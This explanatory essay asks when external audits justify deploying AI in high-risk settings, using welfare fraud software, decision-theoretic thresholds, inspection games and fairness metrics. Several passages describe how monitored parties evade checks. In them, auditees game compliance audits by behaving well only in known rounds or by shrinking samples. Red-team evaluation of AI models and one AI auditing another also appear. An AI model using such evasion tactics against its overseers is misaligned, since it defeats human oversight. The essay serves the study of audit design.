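# When an external audit justifies deploying AI in high-risk settings

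## What external audits are and what makes a setting high-risk

An external audit of AI is an examination of an AI system, or of an organisation that builds or uses one, by people who do not work for that organisation. The auditors compare what the system or organisation does with a stated claim or standard, such as a published accuracy figure or a rule against discrimination, and report how far the two agree. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament made company directors give investors audited accounts, and traces workplace safety auditing to the demands of early trade unions. It also counts field experiments on discrimination among the forerunners of AI auditing. In one, researchers sent employers matching résumés and found that white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks than black-sounding ones. AI auditing draws on both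 accountants' audits, which mostly reassure, and researchers' audits, which mostly expose problems.

Suppose a city wants software to pick which welfare applicants to investigate. The company that sells the software is the supplier, and the city, which will use it on other people, is the operator. The software reads each applicant's address, housing, income, assets and history of benefits. When it flags someone, an investigator may ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit the home. These details come from a real system, Amsterdam's Smart Check. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, on a Dutch government site, lists the data, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the investigators' powers. Now suppose an outside firm audits the model before launch. It tests whether the software wrongly flags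 some groups more often than others, finds no large gap and reports a pass.

The pass is evidence about the questions the firm asked, the version it tested and the data it had. The city still does not know whether this year's applicants resemble the people in the test data, what investigators will do with a flag, or who would stop the software if it went wrong. Amsterdam's own model looked much fairer after the city corrected it, but then showed new biases in a live pilot in 2023. A false pass is an audit that clears an unacceptable system, and the harm it does depends heavily on where the system runs.

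### Three features of a high-risk setting

A setting is high-risk if harm to communities is likely or severe, if the data are sensitive, or if the operator is unaccountable.

Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) cites, as an example of harm, a Black man whom police arrested after a facial recognition tool misidentified him. He had neither bought the tool nor agreed to its use. If such a tool errs more often on one group, that group suffers most of the wrongful stops, even when the tool's average accuracy is high.

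Sensitive data can cause harm even when the software makes no mistakes. The facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing an American Civil Liberties Union test method. It still faced legal action in California, Illinois and the European Union over how it had obtained its face data (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Outsider Oversight*), an issue that accuracy tests don't address.

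An operator is unaccountable if courts, regulators, voters or the people affected cannot in practice make it answer for its conduct. A likely example is the operator of a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites a threat report on the system by the AI company Anthropic. A phone owner who does not know about the monitoring can hardly challenge it in court.

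These features often occur together. People who depend on the state for money, care or protection have to hand over private information to get it, and they cannot go elsewhere. The sensitivity of that information then becomes a reason to keep outsiders away. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, notes that limits on sharing data or classified material may lead some public bodies to assess their own systems. Suppliers also listen to their customers. Raji and colleagues observe that companies making policing software put the needs of police first, although residents may want something different. Complaints do not reliably reveal problems either. Raji and colleagues cite research showing that residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods report fewer street problems to city hotlines, though early complaints to the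 US consumer finance regulator showed, if anything, the opposite pattern.

The EU AI Act has its own definition of "high-risk", based on area of use. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists policing, welfare, health care, hiring, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the areas the Act covers. Systems in this legal category need a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. Depending on the system, either the supplier or an accredited outside body does the assessment.

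### Who audits, when, and what

The auditee is the organisation whose system or conduct an auditor examines. In an internal audit, the auditee's own staff do the work. They know the system, can talk candidly to the engineers and can start before anything goes on sale. But they need their managers' permission to pursue awkward questions or publish their findings, and Bogen reports research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own tests.

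In a contracted audit, outsiders do the work, usually at the auditee's expense. This counts as external on the definition above, though Raji and colleagues reserve "external" for people with no employment or contract ties to the auditee. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job interviews, hired the firm ORCAA to audit it and then made readers accept a legal agreement before they could see the report. A rival, pymetrics, worked with university researchers who published their contract, protocol and budget. The company paid through a research grant before the results came in, and the contract barred it from editing the findings except to protect proprietary information. Bogen presents the pymetrics arrangement as more transparent than HireVue's, but Raji and colleagues still object to it because pymetrics helped to frame the questions. Bogen is looking at control over the findings, and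 Raji and colleagues at control over the questions. Both matter, because an auditee that chooses the questions can make unfavorable findings less likely without editing them.

Journalists, academics and advocacy groups carry out most fully independent audits, often without the auditee's consent. The auditee cannot soften their conclusions, but they tend to have little access. Access ranges from black-box, where the auditor can only submit inputs and observe outputs, to white-box, where the auditor can inspect the model's internal workings. It can also include records, training data and interviews with staff. Bogen points out that a model can pass statistical tests for bias on its outputs while relying on stereotypes that only an internal inspection would reveal. Outside auditors also face obstruction. For example, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying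 how it delivered advertisements.

So independence and access conflict, and timing makes the conflict worse. An audit before deployment can prevent harm, but outsiders can take part only if the supplier invites them or a law gives them access. Bogen finds that highly independent audits are usually feasible only after release. An audit after deployment observes real behaviour but lets the harm happen first. The city needs a test before launch to protect the first applicants and another after launch to see how the software treats them. It probably needs more than one test after launch, since Raji and colleagues credit repeated audits with showing that Facebook's job and housing advertisements kept discriminating after the company had said they would stop.

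Audits also differ in what they examine. A model audit examines the software alone, often with a single figure such as the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a hiring tool passes 30 of every 100 women and 40 of every 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. An audit of the whole decision process also examines how the software's score is used, including the caseworker who reads it, the threshold that triggers an investigation and the appeal afterwards. An audit of an organisation examines how the supplier or operator manages its systems, including what it records, who handles complaints and who has authority to shut a system down.

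A good result at one of these levels does not guarantee a good result at the others. In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) describe an algorithm that US health systems used to find patients in need of extra care by predicting their future costs. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Replacing cost with a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the software predicted cost would have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after the institution has fixed the objective. Safety engineers reached a similar view long ago. Mökander notes that most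 accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors, and few from a failed component. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) accordingly want outside assessors to cover both process and outcomes at every stage of a system's life.

### Information and accountability

An audit gives a finding at one point in time. An oversight body, such as a regulator, court of audit or review board, is a standing institution with a mandate to watch a class of systems or an operator. The difference matters most after the audit ends. A supplier may update its model a week later, and Bogen warns that outside auditors may not notice a material change. An oversight body can come back, demand records and hear complaints. Some of these bodies also have the power to halt, which is the legal or practical ability to stop a deployment because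 of what an audit finds, but many can only make recommendations.

Diakopoulos (2026) argues in *Auditing AI Behavior* that audits produce information but do not guarantee accountability. A regulator, court, newspaper or citizens' group then has to understand the information and use it. He argues that a high-quality audit helps because an auditee that cannot attack the method has less room to dispute what a finding means. But even a sound finding may go unused. Bogen similarly observes that nearly all proposals for AI assessment presume the exercise will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risks it detects, though the proposals differ widely on how.

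The history of Facebook's advertising system shows how long that step can take. Guillaud (2026) recounts it in *Auditer l'IA*, a French review of the book *Auditing AI*. In 2016, ProPublica journalists reported that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race. For years the company maintained that it had solved the problem, while successive outside audits found new evidence of discrimination. The US Justice Department sued, and the parent company, Meta, settled only in 2022. It agreed to pay about $115,000, remove the feature at fault and undergo regular independent audits.

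Guillaud contrasts this with Sabre, the flight reservation system that American Airlines launched in the 1960s. Competitors noticed that it favoured American's own seats and demanded an audit. Regulators eventually banned the bias and required the rules for the calculation to be public. In both cases, discovering the problem was easier than fixing it, and the change came from a public authority that could impose it. The book concludes from such cases that audits can secure fairness. Guillaud is less optimistic, arguing that audits are slow and difficult and rarely lead to heavy penalties for the offender, but that nobody has yet found anything better.

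The Meta settlement also offers a useful design for external audits. As Bogen describes it, an outside reviewer checks the company's quarterly compliance reports against measures written into the agreement. Meta could propose a reviewer, but the government could refuse and ask the court to choose another. The court also handles disputes about what the reviewer may see. The reviewer cannot punish Meta and does not need to, because the arrangement is backed by a court. Mökander draws the same lesson from workplace safety, writing that "no audit is stronger than the institutions backing it."

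### What older audit systems teach

Much of the current discussion about how to build such institutions starts from *Outsider Oversight*. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote it with Peggy Xu, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho of Stanford after noticing that most policy proposals relied on audits that companies would commission, pay for and control themselves. The paper compares thirteen US audit programmes, including those for company accounts, greenhouse gas reports, clinical trials, nursing homes and children's toys, and gathers the research on which features make audits work.

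Their firmest evidence concerns who selects and pays the auditor. Car owners who can choose their own inspector choose lenient ones, and emissions stations that fail too many cars lose customers. In a randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they audited. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, monitors were also more lenient with sites they had inspected before. The best-known failure is Enron, which bought both auditing and consulting from Arthur Andersen and overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. The US responded in part by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee auditors. Later research found that firms the board could inspect produced better audits than firms it could not, which were mostly abroad.

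Every programme in the comparison gave auditors some confidential information, while AI auditors often had to fight for it. Raji and colleagues call this difficulty getting access the most significant weakness of AI auditing, and they reject trade secrecy as an excuse. The US standards institute NIST, for example, tests facial recognition through an interface that lets companies keep their models private. It also matters who controls the access. When managers screened the documents and interviews that PricewaterhouseCoopers used in its labour inspections, the inspectors missed major violations. Inspectors may also see better conditions than usual, since patients at 205 English hospitals found the wards cleaner during inspection periods.

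The paper favours a register of all AI audits, with summaries open to the public or to approved applicants, so that an auditee cannot hide a bad result. It acknowledges that disclosure has drawbacks. In ten US jurisdictions, restaurant hygiene grades became inflated and drew inspectors away from worse hazards. Accounting already has a softer rule, under which the oversight board does not publish a firm's defects if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

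Their review found less support for some popular remedies. The evidence on rotating auditors is mixed, since a new auditor brings a fresh perspective but has to learn the business, and several studies found that stricter licensing didn't improve quality. Training and clear standards have better support. Food inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time on how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial showed that training and peer review made them more consistent. The inspectors had a code to apply, but NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* reports that commenters disagreed on whether independent AI audits were possible before anyone had agreed on criteria. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, still judged audits "probably appropriate for any high-risk application or model".

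Raji and colleagues conclude that the label "third party" guarantees very little. If the auditee picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces few consequences afterwards, the result "may be functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit". On this view, before giving the pass any weight, the welfare city should ask who chose the firm, what the firm could examine and where its report went.

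The paper's survey is selective and mostly American, and it considers design features one at a time, although they may work only in combination. The paper suggests, for instance, that access may matter only when the auditor is also independent. No AI audit regime had a long enough record to test this, so the paper's argument about AI relies on analogies with fields where what is being inspected is usually easier to define.

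## When an audit result should change the decision to deploy

The welfare city has to choose under uncertainty. In decision theory, the decision-maker gives each possibility a probability and each outcome a value, then picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average value. Suppose, as an illustration not based on any real system, that the software has a 0.3 chance of being unacceptable. Deploying an unacceptable system loses 10, deploying an acceptable one gains 2, and not deploying scores 0. Only the proportions between these values affect the decision.

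Without an audit, deployment has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so the city should not deploy, even though the software is probably fine.

How confident would it have to be? If p is the chance that the system is unacceptable, deploying beats not deploying when (1 − p) × gain is larger than p × loss. That rearranges to

p < gain / (gain + loss) = 2/12 = 1/6.

The city can deploy once the audit has lowered the chance that the system is unacceptable from 30% to below about 17%.

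### What a pass is worth

Suppose the outside firm's audit passes 90% of acceptable systems and 10% of unacceptable ones. Out of 1,000 systems like the city's, 700 are acceptable and 630 of those pass. The other 300 are unacceptable and 30 of those pass. The chance that a system that passes is unacceptable is therefore 30 in 660, or about 4.5%. Deployment after a pass is worth about +1.45, so the city should deploy.

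Now suppose a laxer firm passes 60% of unacceptable systems. It would pass 180 of the 300 bad systems, so the chance that a system is unacceptable after a pass is 180 in 810, or about 22%. Deployment is then worth about −0.67, and the city should refuse it, even though both firms report the same result.

The break-even point lies where the losses from false passes equal the gains from true ones. With a false-pass rate of f, that means 300f × 10 = 630 × 2, so f = 0.42. This auditor can miss up to 42% of unacceptable systems before its pass stops justifying deployment. In general,

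highest tolerable false-pass rate = pass rate for acceptable systems × (1 − p)/p × gain/loss.

The same figures can be used to calculate the audit's value of information, which economists define as the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. Without an audit, the city does not deploy and scores 0. With the strict firm, it deploys after a pass, which happens 66% of the time, and averages +0.96 over all cases, so the strict audit is worth 0.96. The lax audit is worth nothing, because the city should not deploy whatever the report concludes. If officials treat any pass as permission, hiring the lax firm leaves the city worse off than having no audit, with an average of −0.54.

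Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, and de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, review how it applies to tuberculosis. The formula is the one above, with withholding the software in the place of giving the drug. Pauker and Kassirer added two further thresholds that mark the range in which a test can change the decision. Outside that range the doctor should do the same thing whatever the test shows. For the city's numbers the ranges are:

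| Audit | A fail should stop deployment if the prior chance of an unacceptable system is above | A pass justifies deployment if that chance is below |
|---|---|---|
| Strict (10% false passes) | 2.2% | 64% |
| Lax (60% false passes) | 4.8% | 23% |

The city's 30% falls inside the strict firm's range and outside the lax firm's.

The tuberculosis research also suggests that thresholds set by feel can be far off. Calculated thresholds for one common form of the disease were around 2–3%, while most physicians said they would not treat below 20–50%. Their estimates of the individual risks were close to those in the literature, so the gap seems to arise when they combine the risks in their heads. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors may also count a death they cause by treating as worse than a death they fail to prevent. Officials buying software might err towards caution because they fear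 a scandal, or towards deployment because they have already promised the savings. They can at least write down the gain, the loss and the threshold before they see the auditor's report.

### Larger losses need better auditors

An audit that is good enough for a scheduling tool may be far too weak for software that decides who loses their income, because a bad decision there does more harm. If the loss rises from 10 to 100 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 17% to about 2%, and the highest tolerable false-pass rate falls from 42% to 4.2%. A pass from the strict firm still leaves a 4.5% chance that the system is unacceptable, so deployment is now worth about −2.6. Deploying after this firm's pass is worthwhile only if the loss is below 42.

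Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the same rule for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from an AI model. The rule sets a threshold by dividing the loss from a bad deployment by the loss from a needless delay, then multiplying by the prior odds that the model is unsafe. To justify deployment, a clean result must be at least that many times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unacceptable one. For the city, the threshold is 5 × 3/7, or about 2.1. The strict firm's pass meets it, being 9 times as likely from an acceptable system, but the lax firm's pass is only 1.5 times as likely and falls short.

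Kaur then uses the rule to calculate how many tests are needed. In her example, a regulator considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as a delay and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be acceptable or unacceptable. An acceptable model does harm half as often as an unacceptable one. If an unacceptable model does harm in 1 response per 100, the regulator needs 915 independent tests with no harmful responses. The number rises to 9,204 if the rate is 1 in 1,000 and to 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000, because each harmless response is weaker evidence when harm is rarer.

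Existing test sets are much smaller than that. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that does harm once per 1,000 responses has a 59% chance of passing them all, which makes AdvBench about as lax as the city's lax firm. A model that does harm half as often would pass 77% of the time. If the city's other numbers stayed the same, a pass would lower the chance that the system is unacceptable from 30% to only about 25%.

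Requiring a perfect score causes a different problem when harms are more frequent. A model with an unacceptable rate of 1 harm per 100 responses would almost never complete 520 prompts without a harmful response, so a perfect score is strong evidence that a model is acceptable. But a model with half that harm rate would get a perfect score only about 7% of the time. An auditor who required one would therefore reject nearly every model, including most of those the city would want to use.

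These calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble real use, but Kaur doubts both assumptions. Test sets often contain many variants of one prompt, and when variants come in groups of ten, even a slight correlation among them cuts the effective number of tests almost in half. Prompts in two popular test sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries, although real attacks may look more like the test sets than ordinary use does. If tests and real use differ, a clean result sets no upper bound on harm in real use unless the tester can argue that the two are linked.

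An auditor can, in principle, measure its false-pass rate by running the whole procedure on a system with a known fault and counting how often it misses the fault. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report the resulting rate. A buyer also needs to know how often the procedure flags acceptable systems. If an auditor flags 90% of bad systems and 85% of good ones, it catches most bad systems, but its results give the buyer very little information about whether a particular system is bad.

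### When someone can stop a bad deployment

Suppose now that an oversight body monitors the software in use and can halt it, so the city no longer bears the full loss every time it deploys a bad system. The body stops a bad system 80% of the time, after a fifth of the loss has occurred. The expected loss from a bad system is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 rather than 10. Deploying without a prior audit is worth 1.4 − 0.3 × 3.6 = +0.32, so the city can deploy.

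That result depends on how reliably and how quickly the body acts. The value turns negative if the body stops bad systems less than two-thirds of the time, or if it stops them 80% of the time but only after more than a third of the loss has occurred. The example also leaves out the chance that the body halts acceptable systems by mistake, which would reduce the gain.

The table gives the average value of the city's best policy, before anyone knows the audit result.

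| | No oversight body | Oversight body as above |
|---|---|---|
| No prior audit | 0 (do not deploy) | +0.32 |
| Lax audit | 0 (do not deploy) | +0.61 |
| Strict audit | +0.96 | +1.15 |

The lax audit adds 0.29 when the body exists, though it was worthless without it. With the body in place, the city would deploy without an audit, so a failed audit can change its decision, and even a lax firm catches 40% of bad systems. Whether a mediocre audit is worth buying can therefore vary by country, depending on what happens after launch.

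If the harm is irreversible and happens at once, the oversight body adds nothing in this way, so the expected loss goes back to 10 and the value to −1.6. Leaked medical records, for example, cannot be recalled. Many harms are partly reversible. A city can repay a benefit that it wrongly stopped, but the family may have lost its home by then.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models the same trade-off for AI as a whole. A planner chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods. The planner learns about harm only from use, and wider use reveals it sooner. If adoption is reversible, the planner may accept an expected loss in the first period to find out whether to continue, but limits adoption if it is irreversible.

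The city's numbers can be used in this model, with the second period weighted at 90% of the first. For a one-off decision, the threshold is 17%, as before. If the planner can reverse course after the first period, full adoption makes sense up to a 27.5% chance of harm. (The draft prints a minus sign in this formula where its payoff equation implies a plus, and 27.5% follows from the plus.) If nobody can reverse the decision, full adoption makes sense only up to 9.5%, and just above that the planner should start with a partial rollout. The city's 30% chance of harm exceeds all three thresholds. Its oversight body could still justify deployment because it steps in after a fifth of the loss, whereas Gans's planner bears the whole first period's loss before learning anything.

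Gans argues for speed on the assumption that faults appear only in use. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that adoption should be gradual, in a model where society learns about the risks over time. Gans calls their assumption "lab learning" because the knowledge arrives whether or not anyone adopts the technology. A prior audit is the closest the city can get to lab learning, since it tests the software without exposing applicants. The more an audit can find before launch, the weaker the case for experimenting on people. Learning from use also fails if nobody notices or reports the harm.

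In separate work, Gans finds that remedies after the fact, especially legal liability, do better than prior restrictions in many scenarios. But liability works only if a court can enforce it against the operator. If the operator is unaccountable, courts can't do this and the oversight body can't halt the system, so the decision to deploy has to depend on what the city or supplier can learn beforehand.

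When deployment is irreversible, waiting can be worthwhile even if the software already looks good enough. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. If the chance of an unacceptable system is only 10%, deploying now is worth +0.8, while waiting for the strict audit and deploying only after a pass is worth +1.52. Waiting is then worthwhile if the delay loses less than 0.72 in value. A delay in which nobody learns anything, such as a six-month pause without a test, has no quasi-option value and only loses the benefits of deploying sooner.

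### Operators who prepare for the inspection

An operator who knows how an inspection works can raise the auditor's false-pass rate. Mathematicians study such situations as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules that it would gain by breaking. In *Inspection Games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) trace the field to the 1960s problem of how to catch states cheating on arms control treaties.

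Ticket checks on Munich's public transport, which Avenhaus (2004) analyses in *Applications of Inspection Games*, are an easier case. A selfish passenger compares the fare with the fine multiplied by the chance of a check. If the fare is 3 euros and the fine 60 (illustrative figures), checking 5% of passengers makes the two equal. With fewer checks, every selfish passenger would ride without a ticket. Munich's real figures roughly satisfied this condition, yet the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason, according to Avenhaus, is that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, so the checks were not random in practice.

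Timing gives the operator a similar advantage. Suppose the inspector can make one inspection in two quarters, and the operator gains as much from an undetected violation as it loses from a detected one. If the inspector always comes in the same quarter, the operator breaks the rules in the other. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for the best schedule, which here is to inspect in the first quarter with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. A violation in the first quarter then goes undetected two times in three. If the operator waits instead, one time in three the inspection will already have happened, and it can safely break the rules in the second quarter. Both plans bring the operator the same average gain, so it cannot exploit the schedule by choosing one over the other.

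An inspector can do even better by announcing the probability of an inspection while keeping the dates secret. Von Stengel shows that if this commitment is credible, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain, but is no longer deterred after the last one. If the only audit takes place before launch, the operator is undeterred from the first day of use, unless another check may follow.

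Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated the problem for companies that report a performance figure over 12 rounds. One company reported honestly in the rounds it knew the auditor would check and overstated the figure by five percentage points in the others. None of five audit policies caught it, including one that chose its four rounds at random but disclosed them. In all 30 runs, an auditor that kept its random choice private caught both a company that cheated throughout and one that guessed the schedule, on average within about the first three rounds.

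Secrecy did not stop another simulated company, which based its reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The smaller sample widened the auditor's margin for chance error from about 3 points to about 10, so the same five-point overstatement fell within it. Auditing every round would not have helped, but requiring a minimum sample size did. That rule would also penalise an honest operator with few cases. Burnat and Davidson made up the companies and their strategies, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate how common or profitable such behaviour is. It does show that quarterly audits may mean very little if the auditee knows the dates or chooses the sample.

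Protecting sensitive data can also hide harm from auditors. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) models an auditor who sees only group statistics, such as each group's rate of false alarms, with random noise added to protect individuals. A developer who knows which statistics the auditor watches closely improves those and leaves the remaining harm where the auditor sees least. In the city's case, the software could work well for the large groups in the audit report and poorly for a small group whose figures are too noisy to read. The fairness gap in the report would shrink without the software becoming any fairer to that small group.

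### Audits that prevent bad systems

The prospect of a serious audit can also help the city, because a supplier may fix its software first or never offer a bad product. If that lowers the chance of an unacceptable system from 30% to 15%, it is below the city's threshold, and deployment is worth +0.2 before anyone reads the report. Even a pass from the lax firm would then justify deployment, which would be worth +0.74.

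Deterrence has a threshold as well. In Avenhaus's model of treaty verification, which here sets false alarms aside, the inspectee obeys the rules if the chance of escaping detection is below

sanction / (sanction + gain from an undetected violation).

If the sanction is one and a half times the gain, the threshold is 60%, so the lax firm is right on the borderline. If the gain is nine times the sanction, the auditor can miss at most 10% of violations. If there is no sanction, the threshold is zero, and an audit deters violations only if the auditor catches every one and someone blocks the deployment each time. An unaccountable operator faces almost no sanction by definition, so an audit gives it little reason to behave better, though the results may still inform others.

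Heavier penalties may not reduce misconduct, because auditors may respond by checking less. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe this effect in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, which studies how to train one AI model to check another. They start from Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh what they gain against the chance of being caught and the penalty if they are. In their model the auditor has incentives too, because checking takes effort and accomplishes little when almost everyone behaves. At the balance point, doubling the penalty halves the rate of checking and leaves the rate of misconduct unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues add that the two sides would not necessarily settle at that point.

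In Munich's ticket game, by contrast, doubling the fine halves the share of passengers who dodge the fare. The transport authority keeps the fines, so a higher fine gives it more reason to check. Penalties on the auditee therefore work better if the auditor also gains from finding violations or loses from missing them. An auditor that the auditee pays and rehires has the opposite incentive. Field experiments are needed to measure how much real audits deter violations and how often real auditors report falsely.

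### Unknown probabilities and other people's losses

The city will rarely have an exact figure, such as 30%, for the chance that a system is unacceptable. Kaur describes the rates of some of the gravest AI harms as "contested and largely unmeasured". But the city can still use the model with a range. If officials believe the chance is between 10% and 50%, the strict firm's pass justifies deployment anywhere in that range, because its limit is 64%. The lax firm's pass justifies deployment only in the lower part of the range. Uncertainty about the system is therefore a reason to insist on a better auditor. If the auditor's false-pass rate is also unknown, the city can't calculate how much a pass should count, and has to rely on indirect signs of quality such as the auditor's access and independence.

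Extra audits may add less evidence than they seem to. If two lax firms make independent mistakes and both pass the software, the chance of an unacceptable system falls to 16%, just under the threshold. If the second firm uses the same method on the same data, it repeats the first firm's mistakes and the chance stays at 22%.

The model also adds gains and losses as if they fell on the same people. The city saves money on fraud, while wrongly flagged applicants lose income and privacy. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption is inefficient when firms do not bear all the damage they cause. In this example, if only 2 of the 10 units of loss fall on the operator, its own threshold is 50% instead of 17%. At a 30% chance of an unacceptable system, the operator would expect to gain 0.8 by deploying without an audit, while the city as a whole, including applicants, would expect to lose 1.6. Whoever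 makes the decision should therefore count the whole loss. The audit's false-pass rate cannot settle whether a gain to some people justifies that loss to others, which is a moral question.

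## The argument that an audit cannot justify some uses

An auditor checks a system against a standard, usually one that someone else chose. If the city in the welfare example hires a firm to check whether its software wrongly flags some groups more than others, the firm can do that well without considering whether the city should investigate applicants this way at all. In the expected-value model, passing that audit doesn't change the city's doubts about the purpose. If officials think there is a one-in-five chance that the purpose itself is harmful, that alone exceeds their threshold of one in six, so even a perfect test of the software's performance can't justify deployment.

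Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019), in *A Mulching Proposal*, take this objection to its extreme. Their satire imitates an ordinary research paper about an algorithm that selects elderly people for a company to turn into nutritious slurry. They assess the algorithm against a well-known ethical framework of fairness, accountability and transparency. Selection rates differ between groups, so they adjust the system until the rates are closer. Anyone selected gets ten seconds to appeal to a drone, and a warning sign counts as consent. The adjusted system does much better on every test but still kills the people it selects.

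The satire shows that a system can pass all these tests and still be monstrous, but it doesn't show how often real audits approve systems with a harmful purpose. A sequel, *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), mocks a newer remedy, aligning a model with the values of many different people. It offers a model that can serve every society, whether that society would choose the elderly, women or immigrants. Consulting more people about whom to select doesn't help if they aren't allowed to say that no one should be selected.

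### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Real purposes are rarely so obviously bad. The US health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need was meant to find patients for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments. It used one year's insurance claims, without the patient's race, to predict medical spending in the next year, and patients with the top 3% of scores qualified automatically. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

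Suppose an auditor tests this software for accuracy. The software is designed to predict spending, so the auditor compares predicted with actual spending and finds a good match. The auditor then checks whether the match is worse for Black patients and finds that patients with the same score go on to cost about the same, whatever their race. The software has passed an accuracy test and a standard fairness test. The fault appears only if someone compares the scores with the patients' health, which neither test uses.

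| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the predicted year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the predicted year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, discrimination and distrust of doctors all reduce the care that Black patients receive. Making the software better at predicting cost would not have helped, because it would have reproduced the spending gap more exactly. At least one outside evaluation overlooked this problem. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

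The rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5% comes from a simulation in which Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the cut-off. Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute the rise to a better target, but changing the target alone raised the share less. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, the Black share of the top group was 14.1% when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions.

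Even a perfect measure of illness might be the wrong target. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, and predicting who is sick cannot show that this is true.

### Predicting people's futures to decide about them

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) build a general argument on this gap between a good prediction and a good decision. They criticize software that uses machine learning to predict a person's future when an institution uses the prediction to decide what happens to that person. COMPAS, which US courts use to assess defendants before trial, is an example. Their criticism does not cover software that applies rules written by officials or software that predicts crime by area. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of the most consequential, including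 the health algorithm.

They describe seven flaws, some of which a thorough auditor could find. The Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so courts there detain too many people. Other flaws lie in the decisions based on the predictions. High bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A college may correctly predict that a student is likely to drop out and offer her extra help, which is wasted if she is leaving only because she is moving to another city.

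Fairness tests are also limited because they can conflict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool labels defendants high or low risk, and that in each of two groups, 60% of those labeled high risk and 10% of those labeled low risk reoffend. If 50% of the first group and 20% of the second reoffend overall, the tool must give the high-risk label to 64% of the people in the first group who would not reoffend, but to only 10% of such people in the second. The tool would pass an audit that checks whether the labels mean the same thing in both groups, but fail one that compares false alarm rates. When groups reoffend at different rates, no tool that makes mistakes can meet both standards, so someone has to make a policy choice about which matters more.

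Wang and colleagues report full or partial evidence of all seven flaws in all eight systems. They chose both the systems and the flaws, and much of the evidence is circumstantial, so the result is less decisive than it sounds. For Velogica, a tool for assessing life insurance applicants, they found only partial evidence for each flaw. They attribute this to developers' secrecy, which is probably part of the reason, but a lack of evidence can't show that a system fails.

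Wang and colleagues also stop short of calling for a ban. They call these systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the developer or operator has to justify a system before using it, and they supply 27 questions to answer. The justification must be stronger when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go elsewhere and when the decision imposes a burden, all of which apply to the city's software. They also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harms. The 2024 version rewords their thesis to say that such systems "fail on their own terms", a claim that evidence can test.

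### Whether to use a system at all

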